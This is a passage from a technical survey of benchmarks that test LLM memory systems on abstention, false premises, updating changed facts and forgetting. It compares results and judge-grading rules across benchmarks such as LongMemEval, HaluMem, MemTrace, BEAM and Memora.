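| Kind | Why the model should abstain | Similar question about chat memory |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no agreed answer | "Will I still be seeing Dr. Smith in ten years?" |
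| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "How often do I see my dentist, Dr. Smith?" |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | "What does Dr. Smith charge now?", a year after the user last mentioned a price |
| Subjective | The answer depends on who is asking | "Is Dr. Smith a good therapist?" |
| Underspecified context | The material lacks a detail the answer needs | "How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" |
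| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants to know | "When is my appointment?", from a user who has several |

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. An LLM judge decided which responses counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Average recall barely changed across three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

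Models trained to reason step by step before answering were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24% lower on average, even on mathematics and science questions, where this training is supposed to help most. The reasoning models often made up the missing detail. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. Letting s1.1 reason longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

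Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question) that described when not to answer. It made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, and rarely caused them to abstain wrongly. The researchers recommend such a prompt as a practical measure, but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

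These findings support the case for leaving abstention out of memory tests. Abstention rose or fell with the model's training and with a short set of instructions, with no memory involved. Papers on memory systems use different reader models and instructions, so their abstention scores may differ for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, the LoCoMo answering prompt in *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* calls for an accurate and concise answer from the retrieved excerpts, but doesn't mention that the excerpts might not contain one. If a system fabricates an answer, it may be because of that prompt.

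Other results in *AbstentionBench* suggest that abstention isn't a single general skill. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset, and no model did best on every dataset. A model that declines to predict the distant future may still answer the question about Dr. Johnson. A general abstention test therefore can't replace one that uses remembered conversations, even if the skill belongs entirely to the answering model.

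The models in *AbstentionBench*, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old by now, dating from 2024 and early 2025. The 24% figure comes from two early open reasoning models, and when Kirichenko and colleagues varied o1's reasoning effort, the results were mixed. Yadav's much newer reader, Qwen 3.8 27B, did well on LongMemEval's abstention questions but far less well on BEAM's. Current models can clearly abstain well on some material, but these results don't show whether training in reasoning still makes abstention worse, because Yadav did not compare the model with a version without that training.

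### One reader, several memories

The argument for leaving abstention out of memory tests holds if the same reader model abstains equally well with every memory system. Unanswerable questions would then add the same amount to every system's score and would not help anyone choose between memories. A company selling a finished assistant would still need to test abstention, but only once for each reader model. If the same reader abstains well with one memory and badly with another, the memory is part of the cause, and a memory test that ignores abstention misses a difference between systems.

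To test whether memory affects abstention, a tester has to keep the answering model and its instructions fixed, change the memory, and ask enough unanswerable questions to detect a difference. Later sections answer this question.

The results so far are mixed. With Yadav's reader, abstention scores on LongMemEval hardly differed between MemStrata and Letta, while update scores differed more. The view predicts this pattern, but 30 abstention questions are too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

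The 2024 LoCoMo scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo count against the view, since the same model's score on adversarial questions fell from 12.8% to 2.1% when it received more of the conversation. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model, when limited to 4,000 tokens, often couldn't see the passage about Melanie's race and so had less text that could lead to a wrong answer.

*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* comes close to a proper test of this view. It compares several memory systems on the same questions, once with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader model for all of them and once with Claude Opus 4.5. Two of the systems share one store of memories and differ only in how they use it to answer a question. But the comparison covers only the 1,540 ordinary questions. Running the other 446 through the same set-up would show directly whether a reader's ability to abstain depends on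 the memory behind it.

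## The view that each fact should be followed through every condition

A system with a high score on LongMemEval's update questions can give the current value of most user facts that have changed. The score doesn't show whether the system also knows the earlier values, or whether it would object if the user's next question misstated one. Testers could find out by asking several questions about the same fact, but they usually score each question separately and average the scores within each category. Since late 2025, several research groups have argued that the category is the wrong unit of analysis. They instead follow a single fact, or a single change to memory, and record what happens to it.

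### From the conversation to the answer

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, follow facts from the conversation into the memory and out again. They describe the process as

$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{y} = A(R(\hat{M}, q), q)$$

$D$ is the conversation, $E$ extracts facts from it, $U$ updates the facts already stored, and $\hat{M}$ is the resulting memory. $R$ retrieves material for the question $q$, and $A$ is the reader model that writes the answer $\hat{y}$. An ordinary benchmark checks only $\hat{y}$, whereas HaluMem has separate answer keys for extraction, updating and question answering. The tester feeds in one session at a time and, immediately after each one, checks what the system stored.

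In one example, a user says they now find parrots fascinating and need to rethink their earlier dislike of them. A system that then stores a dislike of parrots has failed at extraction. In another example, the user's health worsens from good to poor and the system keeps the old value, which is a failed update.

Language models wrote the lives and conversations of 20 invented users. The answer keys list 14,948 facts, including 3,122 updates. Of the 3,467 questions, 828 ask about something the user never mentioned and 769 contradict something the user said. LongMemEval has a total of 30 questions for these two situations.

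GPT-4o judges each update and each answer to be correct, a hallucination or an omission. For answers, hallucination covers stale values and fabrications, and omission covers over-abstention and incomplete replies. The table gives results for the shorter version, which has about 160,000 tokens per user.

| System | Facts extracted | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated | Answers omitted |
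|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 0.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |

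Almost all the failed updates were omissions. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the low rate of wrong updates as reliability, because few facts reached the updating step, and a system cannot update a fact it never stored. They also looked for each update among the ten most relevant memories the system returned, so some updates counted as missed may have been stored but not retrieved.

Most of the systems answered far more questions correctly than their update scores would suggest, partly because a system can correctly say it doesn't know something the user never mentioned without having stored anything. In the longer version of the benchmark, which adds irrelevant conversation up to a million tokens per user, Mem0 extracted only 3.2% of the facts but still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly.

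### Operations on memory

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks changes to memory instead of facts. A user can introduce a fact, correct it, ask the assistant to forget it, or reveal a preference through several hints, and each of these operations should change the memory in a particular way. For each operation, the benchmark records the fact it applies to, the old and new values, and the user's exact words. The Dr. Smith case, which is not in the benchmark, would be an update. Some items contain a sequence of about four operations.

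Some questions test whether the system can identify which message triggered the operation, which fact it changed or what the memory should now hold. Others test whether it can pick the right value from similar candidates, use the fact in a task such as filling in a form, or reconstruct the sequence of states. Each of the 2,006 questions comes in two settings. In one, the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens long, comes directly before the question. In the other, its parts are scattered through about 61,000 tokens of mostly unrelated chat.

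GPT-4.1-mini picked the right value from similar candidates 95.6% of the time in the short setting and 96.3% in the long one, but its accuracy at reconstructing the sequence of states fell from 86.6% to 46.3%. Mem0 had an even wider gap in the long setting, with 93.8% on choosing between candidates and 8.5% on sequences. A system could therefore get a near-perfect update score on easy choices between an old and a new value even if it can't reconstruct how the value changed.

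GPT-4.1-mini did much better when a keyword search supplied whole sessions rather than single turns. Its accuracy on questions about updates rose from 51.9% to 82.1%, and its rate of stale values across the benchmark fell from 13.6% to 4.2%. A single turn can contain a value without its later correction, or a correction without what it corrects.

A model can also score well on accuracy when its memory state is bad. When the evidence came directly before the question, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o (87.9% against 85.0%) but twice as likely to reuse values the user had asked it to forget (26.5% against 13.2%). MemOps has no category for facts that the user never mentioned, so forgetting is its closest test of abstention.

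Several of the researchers behind HaluMem and MemOps also worked on MemOS, which beat Mem0 on both benchmarks. This overlap is a reason for caution about the ranking, but it matters less for comparisons of one model with itself, such as the drop in GPT-4.1-mini's sequence score.

### One fact, many questions

MemTrace, a benchmark from June 2026, tests the same fact with different questions. A separate paper of the same name traced errors through Mem0 and other systems. The benchmark's developers turned 835 facts about HaluMem's 20 users into 15,422 questions, which they put to 13 systems: three models reading the full context, four retrieval set-ups and six explicit memory systems.

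The questions about each fact vary in three ways. The first is memory age, or how many sessions ago the fact came up. The second is question type, which can be about the current state, an earlier state or the trajectory, meaning how the fact changed. For Dr. Smith, the answers would be "every week", "every two weeks" and "from every two weeks to every week". The third is the evidence, which can be present, be missing or contradict what the question assumes.

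HippoRAG-v2, a retrieval system that links passages in a graph, did best overall on old facts. It answered 45.4% of current-state questions and 50.9% of earlier-state questions correctly, but only 13.4% of trajectory questions. Some of that drop is expected because a trajectory question needs two values instead of one. If success on each value were independent, HippoRAG-v2 would get both right for about 23% of facts. The remaining shortfall suggests that ordering the values is also difficult, though it may partly reflect facts that changed more than once.

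On trajectory questions, memory age affected the models with full context most. Qwen3.5-35B had the best score of all 13 systems on recent changes, at 49.0%, but scored only 6.7% on old ones. MemTrace suggests that old and new mentions compete with each other and with everything said since. Other researchers have tested this explanation directly, using competing old and new values. Mem0 fell only from 9.6% to 8.2%, because its score was already low. On old facts, nine of the 13 systems were better at giving an earlier state than the current one.

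A single update score would miss these differences. The systems' rankings on current-state and trajectory questions correlated at only about 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A developer who chose a system by its current-state score could easily pick one that is poor at explaining changes.

### Abstaining and correcting

The results for missing and conflicting evidence are the most relevant to whether these skills are separate. The assistant only has to abstain on the question about Dr. Johnson, but on the one about "my dentist, Dr. Smith" it has to use what it remembers to contradict what the user says. The table shows how six of the systems handled each kind of question.

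| System | False premises: corrected | False premises: abstained | Unmentioned facts: abstained | Unmentioned facts: marked right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 14.6% | 82.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| A-Mem | 20.1% | 78.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| BM25 (keyword search of the original text) | 76.7% | 20.3% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 80.2% | 11.7% | 57.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, full context | 79.8% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
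| Qwen3.5-35B, full context | 88.6% | 8.4% | 24.8% | 89.6% |

Mem0 would look almost perfect on a test that asked only about unmentioned facts. When a question contained a false premise, it usually abstained too, treating a contradiction as missing information. It gave a false answer to only 2.7% of these questions. Systems also score low on contradictions in BEAM.

Qwen3.5-35B has the opposite profile. It abstained on 24.8% of the questions about unmentioned facts, yet the judge marked 89.6% of its replies right. Both scores are possible because the judge decides separately whether a reply's main point is right and what type of response it is. For an unmentioned fact, "right" means little more than that the reply invents nothing. Qwen's 89.6% of right answers and 10.4% of hallucinations add up to 100%.

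About 65% of Qwen's replies therefore passed without counting as abstentions. They were probably something like "You see Dr. Smith every week, but you haven't mentioned a Dr. Johnson," which invents nothing but does more than decline to answer. Qwen hallucinated more often on these questions than any other system, but the gap between its 10.4% and Mem0's 0.7% is much smaller than the abstention rates suggest.

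Comparing Mem0 with Qwen changes both the memory and the reader model, so it can't show which is responsible for the difference. BM25 is a better comparison for Mem0 because both used GPT-4o-mini as the reader. They abstained about equally often on unmentioned facts, but BM25 corrected five times as many false premises. BM25 also shows that a system can be good at both abstaining and correcting false premises.

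The systems had different answering instructions, however. MemTrace reran the questions on four of them with a shared prompt, still using GPT-4o-mini as the reader.

| System | False premises corrected: own prompt | False premises corrected: common prompt | Unmentioned facts, abstained: own prompt | Unmentioned facts, abstained: common prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2 | 80.2% | 33.8% | 57.5% | 96.5% |
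| REMem | 35.1% | 13.6% | 94.0% | 99.9% |
| SimpleMem | 74.0% | 63.4% | 28.7% | 95.9% |
| Mem-T | 72.0% | 64.7% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

With the common prompt, all four systems abstained on more than 92% of the questions about unmentioned facts, so most of the earlier differences between them had come from the instructions. This supports leaving simple abstention out of memory tests, since the reader and its prompt largely determined it. But the rate at which the systems corrected false premises still ranged from 13.6% to 64.7% with the same reader and prompt, so the memory must have contributed. All four corrected fewer false premises when the prompt made them abstain more.

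Correction also depends on the reader model. When Gemini-3-Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini as the reader, Mem0's correction rate rose from 14.6% to 59.8%, while HippoRAG-v2's fell from 80.2% to 69.9%. Mem0 had evidently stored enough to correct many of the false premises. In a check of 40 false-premise questions for one user, one of Mem0's top three search results was highly relevant in 32 cases. Mem0 gives the reader short, isolated facts, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect that one of them contradicted the question. Showing GPT-4o-mini how closely each fact matched the question raised the correction rate from 13.3% to 26.3% for three users, but the same change with Gemini-3-Flash reduced abstention on unmentioned facts from 88.7% to 68.8%.

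MemTrace's false-premise questions also differ in wording from its questions about unmentioned facts, which could explain part of the gap. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled design for user preferences. Its tests keep the question and four answer choices the same and change one element of the history, so that the user has kept, withdrawn or replaced a preference. Any difference in the answers must come from the history. The set has only 90 tests on ten topics.

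### Where the wrong answers come from

MemTrace also tested whether systems fail because they can't find the evidence or because they don't use it. For 300 questions, it searched the histories with a simple search model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The search found the session with the evidence for 279 of them. The original answers had solved only 59 of those 279, leaving 220 answered wrong even though a simple search could find the evidence. Across the 13 systems, 69.2% to 88.2% of the 279 questions remained unsolved.

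The developers then gave GPT-4o-mini the evidence for each system's unsolved questions, and it answered 80.4% to 83.9% of them correctly. In a separate test on 120 especially hard questions, the model answered 80% to 85% correctly once it had the evidence. The developers conclude that the main bottleneck is using evidence, because failures where the evidence was available outnumbered those where it was missing by ten to one.

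That conclusion depends on what counts as reaching the evidence. A search counted as successful if it found the right session, which may contain 20 or more exchanges on other matters. Most of the systems were also tested with a search other than their own. If Mem0 had discarded a detail when it extracted facts, that detail would still count as within reach because it remained in the original conversation. The developers call the tenfold difference a directional finding that depends on the search model.

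*EvalMem* (2026) examines each system's own store and search results, and finds faults in retrieval most often. Across seven memory systems tested on LoCoMo, including the adversarial questions, 22.1% of all questions got a wrong answer with a retrieval fault, 7.7% got one with a storage fault, and 6.5% got one with a reader fault. A wrong answer could have more than one fault. The order was the same on LongMemEval-S, at 18.3%, 8.5% and 5.4%.

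Much of the disagreement comes from how the two tests classify errors. If the right passage appears late in the search results or among a lot of irrelevant text, EvalMem counts a retrieval fault, while MemTrace counts a failure to use evidence. In both tests, the reader usually does well when it gets only the relevant evidence, so a developer could reasonably start by improving what the search passes on.

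The weak point also varies with the form of the memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) finds that retrieval from the original text loses most of its information in the search. With notes written by a model, the search accounts for only 6% of the shortfall, and the paper recommends writing better notes. *MemAudit* (2026) compares what a memory store contains with what its normal search returns. In most of the systems it tests, 8 to 18 percentage points fewer of the known facts about the user are recovered when access is limited to the top results.

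MemTrace's evidence is narrow in other ways. All of its facts come from one set of 20 invented users, and ten of its 13 systems use GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as their reader. When a second LLM judge regraded 200 replies, its agreement with the first on response type was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A newer reader may make fewer of the errors that MemTrace attributes to evidence use. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini with four memory systems and found that it rarely went wrong once it had the right memories. One test stores an essay about Yuki Tanaka, who can't eat shellfish, and then asks whether Noah Brooks, whom the essay never mentions, eats it. *MemFail* treats a wrong answer there as a sign of a storage fault, whereas under the previous view it would be the reader's error. The texts in *MemFail* average at most about 300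 tokens, though, so GPT-5-mini had far less irrelevant material to sort through than the readers in MemTrace.

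## How refusals and updates are marked

All the scores so far depend on marking rules that differ between benchmarks, so the same reply can pass under one rule and fail under another. Most questions have a short reference answer, such as a name or a date, that a tester can compare with the reply. Refusals and updates are harder to mark because an assistant can word a refusal in many ways, and a reply about a changed fact can contain both the right value and the wrong one.

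### Recognising a refusal

LoCoMo has the simplest rule. For an adversarial question, its scoring code gives 1 if the reply contains a phrase such as "no information available" and 0 if it doesn't. This check takes almost no computation and always gives the same reply the same score, but it ignores meaning. "You never told me about a race" would get 0. "There is no information available about Caroline's race, but she realised that self-care is important" would get 1, although it credits Caroline with Melanie's conclusion. Unless the tester tells the reader model which phrase to use, the score partly measures the model's choice of words.

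An LLM judge can recognise a refusal however it is worded. *DeferMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system, uses an LLM judge for LoCoMo's adversarial questions and leaves their reference answers blank. The judge may pass a reply to these questions only if it "clearly indicates that the question cannot be answered". Under the same instructions, the judge should grade answers to ordinary questions generously.

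LongMemEval's judge is GPT-4o, which answers yes or no. Wu and colleagues wrote separate instructions for different question types. Their paper prints the prompts for updates, time and preferences, and a general one for other questions, but leaves out the abstention prompt, which is in their released code. dr-frmr (2025) reproduces it in a GitHub test script, *longmem-gemini-3-pro-full-context*. The papers *LycheeMemory V2* and *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) print the same text. The judge receives the question, an explanation of why it has no answer, and the reply, and decides whether the reply "correctly identifies the question as unanswerable". An acceptable reply may state that the information is incomplete, or that "some other information is given but the asked information is not".

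That allowance is sensible, since an assistant that mentions Dr. Smith when asked about Dr. Johnson is more helpful than one that just refuses. But the judge isn't instructed to check the other information and doesn't receive the chat history.

The script chooses the judge's instructions by checking for "_abs" in the item number before it checks the question type. An update question altered to test abstention therefore gets the abstention prompt but keeps its update label. In the run that dr-frmr posted, Gemini 3 Pro read the full histories and got 74 of the 78 update questions right. Six of those 78 are abstention questions, so the score combines answers graded under two sets of instructions.

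dr-frmr's script records a pass if the judge's output contains "yes" anywhere. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), a paper on memory retrieval, warns that this kind of matching would count "the answer is not yes" as a yes, and leaves unclear verdicts out of the score instead. The risk is probably small in dr-frmr's script because the judge can write only ten tokens. A failed call to the judge is a more serious problem, because the script then checks whether the assistant's reply contains the expected answer word for word. Almost no correct refusal would pass, since the expected answer to an abstention question is a full explanation.

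A judge also has to mark refusals when the question does have an answer. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* includes a second judge prompt with an explicit rule that "I don't know" fails whenever the reference answer contains facts. Replies that point to the wrong person, time or place also fail under this prompt, so over-abstention gets the same mark as a fabrication.

LongMemEval's judge can pass both a reply that only refuses and one that corrects the question's premise, so its yes-or-no mark doesn't show which kind the assistant gave. MemTrace records the type of response separately from its correctness.

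### The repair of BEAM's judge

BEAM breaks the ideal answer into criteria. For most question types, an LLM judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average is the score for the question. This suits long answers, such as summaries, which can include some of the required points and miss others. When a criterion forbids something, the reply must leave it out and still address the question, so an irrelevant reply doesn't earn the mark.

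In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported and fixed two problems with this judge. The prompt printed in the BEAM paper includes the user's question, but the released program left it out, even though the judge's instructions still required it to give 0 to any reply that didn't address the question.

The second problem was specific to abstention. When a question asked how often the user sees Dr. Johnson, a judge could decide that the reply "You haven't mentioned a Dr. Johnson" fails to address it and give the reply 0. Zhou and colleagues added a clarification that saying information is absent counts as addressing the question. Such a reply earns credit only if the criterion is about that absence, so the change doesn't reward over-abstention.

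Without this repair, the released judge may have marked some correct refusals as wrong, which would make abstention scores too low. Yadav's BEAM abstention score of 0.575 for MemStrata, for example, is therefore comparable with Zhou and colleagues' results only if the same version of the judge marked both. Zhou and colleagues also changed how the judge matches events in questions about the order of events. The released version checks each line of a reply against each reference event and accepts the first match, while the repaired version pairs all the lines and events in one step.

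### When a reply contains the old value

LongMemEval's update prompt accepts a reply that contains "some previous information along with an updated answer", as long as the updated answer is the required one. A stricter rule could fail "You used to see Dr. Smith every two weeks, but now it's every week", which is arguably the best possible reply. "You see Dr. Smith every two weeks or every week" is harder to grade because it includes the right value without identifying it as the current one. The prompt leaves the judge to decide whether that is enough.

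Some later papers use looser wording. *EnSIMem* (2026), which describes another memory system, tells its judge to "accept the updated answer even if older information is also present". A reply that gives both the old and new values without committing to either can therefore pass more easily.

*SimpleMem* (2026) replaces LongMemEval's official prompts with one general prompt. The paper describes this prompt as strict about meaning and time, but the prompt includes instructions to "be generous" and to accept a reply "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference answer. A judge that followed these literally would accept an outdated answer, since "every two weeks" is on the same topic as "every week". The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may well be stricter than its instructions, but LongMemEval scores marked with this prompt still aren't comparable with scores marked with the official ones.

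*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) objects to the update category more generally, because the category tests whether a system retrieves the latest fact, not whether the system has removed the old one. The paper's own benchmark, ForgetEval, searches for exact strings in what a memory store returns, without an LLM judge. This works well for checking whether a store has deleted something, but it would be a poor way to mark an assistant's final reply, since a string search can't distinguish "you used to see her every two weeks" from "you see her every two weeks".

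### A penalty for obsolete memory

In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) deduct marks when a reply uses obsolete information. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people's conversations with an assistant over a week, a month and a quarter. In the quarterly version, each person has about 2,000 sessions, and an average of 14.8 updates or deletions bear on each question. They count at most two per question in LongMemEval. Memora's questions cover remembering, reasoning and recommending. For example, a user may ask how their grocery budget stands, or want a film suggestion after growing tired of a director.

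Each question has one list of valid information that the reply must include and another of obsolete information that it must leave out. Three LLM judges vote on each criterion. Memory presence accuracy (MPA) is the share of the first list that the reply includes, and forgetting absence accuracy (FAA) is the share of the second list that it leaves out. The final score is called forgetting-aware memory accuracy (FAMA):

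$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda\,(1 - \text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the numbers of criteria on the two lists. The table applies the formula to the question about Dr. Smith, which is not in Memora. It assumes one criterion of each kind, so $\lambda$ is one half.

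| Reply | MPA | FAA | FAMA | LongMemEval's update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Every week" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| "It used to be every two weeks, but now it's every week" | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the judges | 0.5 or 1 | Pass |
| "Every two weeks or every week" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Depends on the judge |
| "Every two weeks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 0 | Fail |

FAMA distinguishes a clear update from a reply that hedges between two values, which LongMemEval's rule may not do. But FAMA can penalise an assistant for accurately describing the past if the judges apply the second criterion strictly. Because scores can't go below zero, a reply that gives only a stale value scores the same as a refusal.

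The penalty for obsolete items is also fairly mild. Each obsolete item subtracts $1/(N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}})$, while each valid item adds $1/N_{\text{presence}}$. An assistant that can't tell which frequency is current gets 0.5 for giving both and 0 for refusing. Picking one at random would also average 0.5.

Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems and found that ordinary scoring hid much of the harm from longer histories. The totals here add up the three tasks, so the maximum is 300. A-Mem scored 118.0 for including valid information in the weekly version and 118.6 in the quarterly one, which suggests no decline. But its penalty for obsolete information rose from 9.1 to 37.9 points, and the average penalty for the six systems rose from 18.2 to 29.5.

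The models that read the histories directly showed the opposite trend. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, their average penalty fell from 32.6 points to 17.8 as the histories grew longer. Uddin and colleagues don't regard this as better memory, because the longer histories didn't fit in the models' context windows and the models had lost much of the relevant information.

The penalty also changed the ranking of systems in the monthly version.

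| System | Valid information included | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 105.4 | 15.4 | 90.0 |
| MemoryOS | 112.8 | 28.4 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 112.0 | 29.5 | 82.5 |

For each task, Uddin and colleagues examined 25 errors from the memory system that performed best on it. Outdated information caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. Incomplete retrieval caused most of the remembering errors and all of the reasoning errors. LongMemEval tests updates with direct questions about the current value, so it would miss cases where an assistant acts on an old preference without stating it.

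All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so a newer model might repeat fewer obsolete facts. The conversations are also simulated, and the program that generated them recorded every change. Real users are often less clear about changing their minds, which would make both lists of criteria harder to write.

### A stale value in a correct refusal

An abstention mark may not show what else a reply said. For example, the judge marked Hindsight's reply about Dr. Johnson correct, although the reply added that the user sees Dr. Smith every two weeks.

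The memory with that frequency is dated 21 May 2023, and the one with weekly visits is dated 24 May. The question is dated 16 June, more than three weeks after the change, so the reply is a failed update.

A judge following LongMemEval's abstention prompt couldn't have caught the error, because the judge receives neither the history nor a reference frequency for Dr. Smith. The item is also classed as a knowledge-update question, so a reply with a stale value counts as a success in the category meant to detect stale values.

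The table shows how the other rules would mark the same reply. Only the LongMemEval mark is a real result.

| Rule | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo's phrase check | 0 | The refusal is clear but doesn't use the required phrase |
| DeferMem's judge | Correct | The reply clearly indicates that there is no answer |
| LongMemEval's abstention judge | Correct | The reply recognises that the question is unanswerable |
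| BEAM's repaired judge | 1, if the only criterion is about the missing information | The stale frequency matters only if another criterion forbids it |
| FAMA, with one criterion for the refusal and one against the old frequency | 0.5 | The reply refuses correctly but repeats the obsolete value |

BEAM and FAMA would catch the error only if the tester had written a criterion about Dr. Smith for a question about Dr. Johnson. The companion question wouldn't have caught it, because Hindsight answered that one correctly. A more reliable check would compare every claim in a reply with the dated history, including claims the user didn't ask for.

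The judge is stricter when the reply gives a value for the thing the user asked about. In the question about the Software Engineer Manager role, the expected answer was that the information was insufficient, and the judge failed Hindsight's answer of five engineers for giving a specific number and a different role. The count may also be wrong, because the top memory in the search results describes a team of four engineers joined by the user's manager for an outing. The judge's explanation doesn't mention this.

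### Agreement between judges and people

Wu and colleagues checked LongMemEval's judge against human experts on 30 questions of each type, using replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. On update questions, the judge's verdicts matched the experts' for all 30 replies from each model. On abstention questions, they matched for 29 of GPT-4o's replies and 27 of Llama's. Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the replies being open-ended.

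Four disagreements in 60 are too few to show that refusals are much harder to mark than updates. But they matter for the published scores, because the benchmark has only 30 abstention questions. The memory systems compared earlier scored between 27 and 29 on them, so one to three wrong marks could account for the whole difference. The overall agreement of more than 97% is a poor guide to this risk, since most of the other question types have shorter and more definite answers.

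Other judges show similar or lower agreement. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) reports 95% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and human markers on 100 questions, or 0.897 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The errors ran about equally in both directions. Uddin and colleagues found that people agreed with their judges 88.3% of the time, but this figure is for single criteria rather than whole answers, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

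An agreement figure applies to a particular model and prompt. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and their figure of more than 97% may not hold for other setups. Zhou and colleagues use the official LongMemEval prompts with GPT-4o mini, while *SimpleMem* changes both the model and the prompt. When comparing a retrieval score of 67.4% with the 60.6% from Wu and colleagues' full-context test, An notes that a different judge marked each.

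High agreement also can't reveal a fault in the rule itself. A person following LongMemEval's abstention instructions would probably have passed the reply about Dr. Johnson too, since they require only that the reply identify the question as unanswerable.

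## Why assistants repeat facts that have been replaced

An assistant can give a stale value even after its user has plainly stated the new one. The memory software may have failed to store the new value, the search may have missed it, or the reader model may have received both values and used the old one. HaluMem's results point towards storage and search, because the systems it tested mostly failed to return the new value. MemTrace's results point towards reading, because the systems it tested got most questions wrong even when a simple search could find the evidence. Experiments from September and October 2026 separate these causes better by controlling which statements the reader model receives. They cover changes that the user states, not changes implied by an event the user mentions.

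### Four ways to handle a change

What the reader sees depends partly on what the software did with the old value. Suppose a memory holds "sees Dr. Smith every two weeks" and the user then mentions weekly sessions. Developers have four main ways to handle the change, and some systems combine them.

| Method | What the software does | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Append and date | Stores the new statement next to the old one | Nothing, but the reader has to pick the right value every time |
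| Overwrite | Puts the new value in place of the old one | The earlier value, and any way to undo a mistaken update |
| Mark as superseded | Keeps both values, labels the old one as out of date and leaves it out of normal searches | The current value drops out of sight if the software labels the wrong one |
| Delete | Removes the record it judges to be out of date | The earlier value, or the only copy of the current one if the software is wrong |

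Raw-history retrieval always appends, while Mem0 can also overwrite or delete.

Overwriting, marking and deleting all require the software to decide whether a new statement replaces an old one. *MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lives in Delhi and then moves to Mumbai. Mumbai is now the right answer to "Where do I live?", but Delhi is still the right answer to a question about the user's previous city. The statement "I stay in Delhi when visiting family" doesn't replace anything, because the user can do this and still live in Mumbai.

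Plans can also look like changes to stored facts. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes a system in which "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul" but "thinking about moving to London" does not. The system assigns each fact to a slot for a subject and an attribute, such as the user's home city. A new value can replace the old one in the same slot, but when confidence in the replacement is low, the system keeps both.

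An assistant can also repeat a replaced fact when a value changes back to an earlier one. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested a rule-based program that sorts statements by date and ignores exact repeats. If a user switches from A to B and then back to A, the program treats the last statement as a repeat of the first and keeps B as the current value. In a small check, Mem0 with Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10 of 17 questions right when a value had changed in one direction, but only 4 of 17 when it had changed back.

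### MemoryAgentBench's forgetting task

Several of the experiments on old values use a task from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025). One of the four abilities it tests is selective forgetting, which means revising, overwriting or removing stored information when new evidence contradicts it. A system can pass this test without forgetting anything, because the questions only require answers based on the newest facts.

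The FactConsolidation task uses pairs of facts from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. One fact in each pair is true, and the other is a false rewrite that comes later in the text. The statements are numbered, and the system is instructed to treat higher numbers as newer and to resolve any conflict in favor of the newer statement. For example, Pierre Beaumarchais is first given as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Thomas Kyd is given later, so the expected answer is Kyd.

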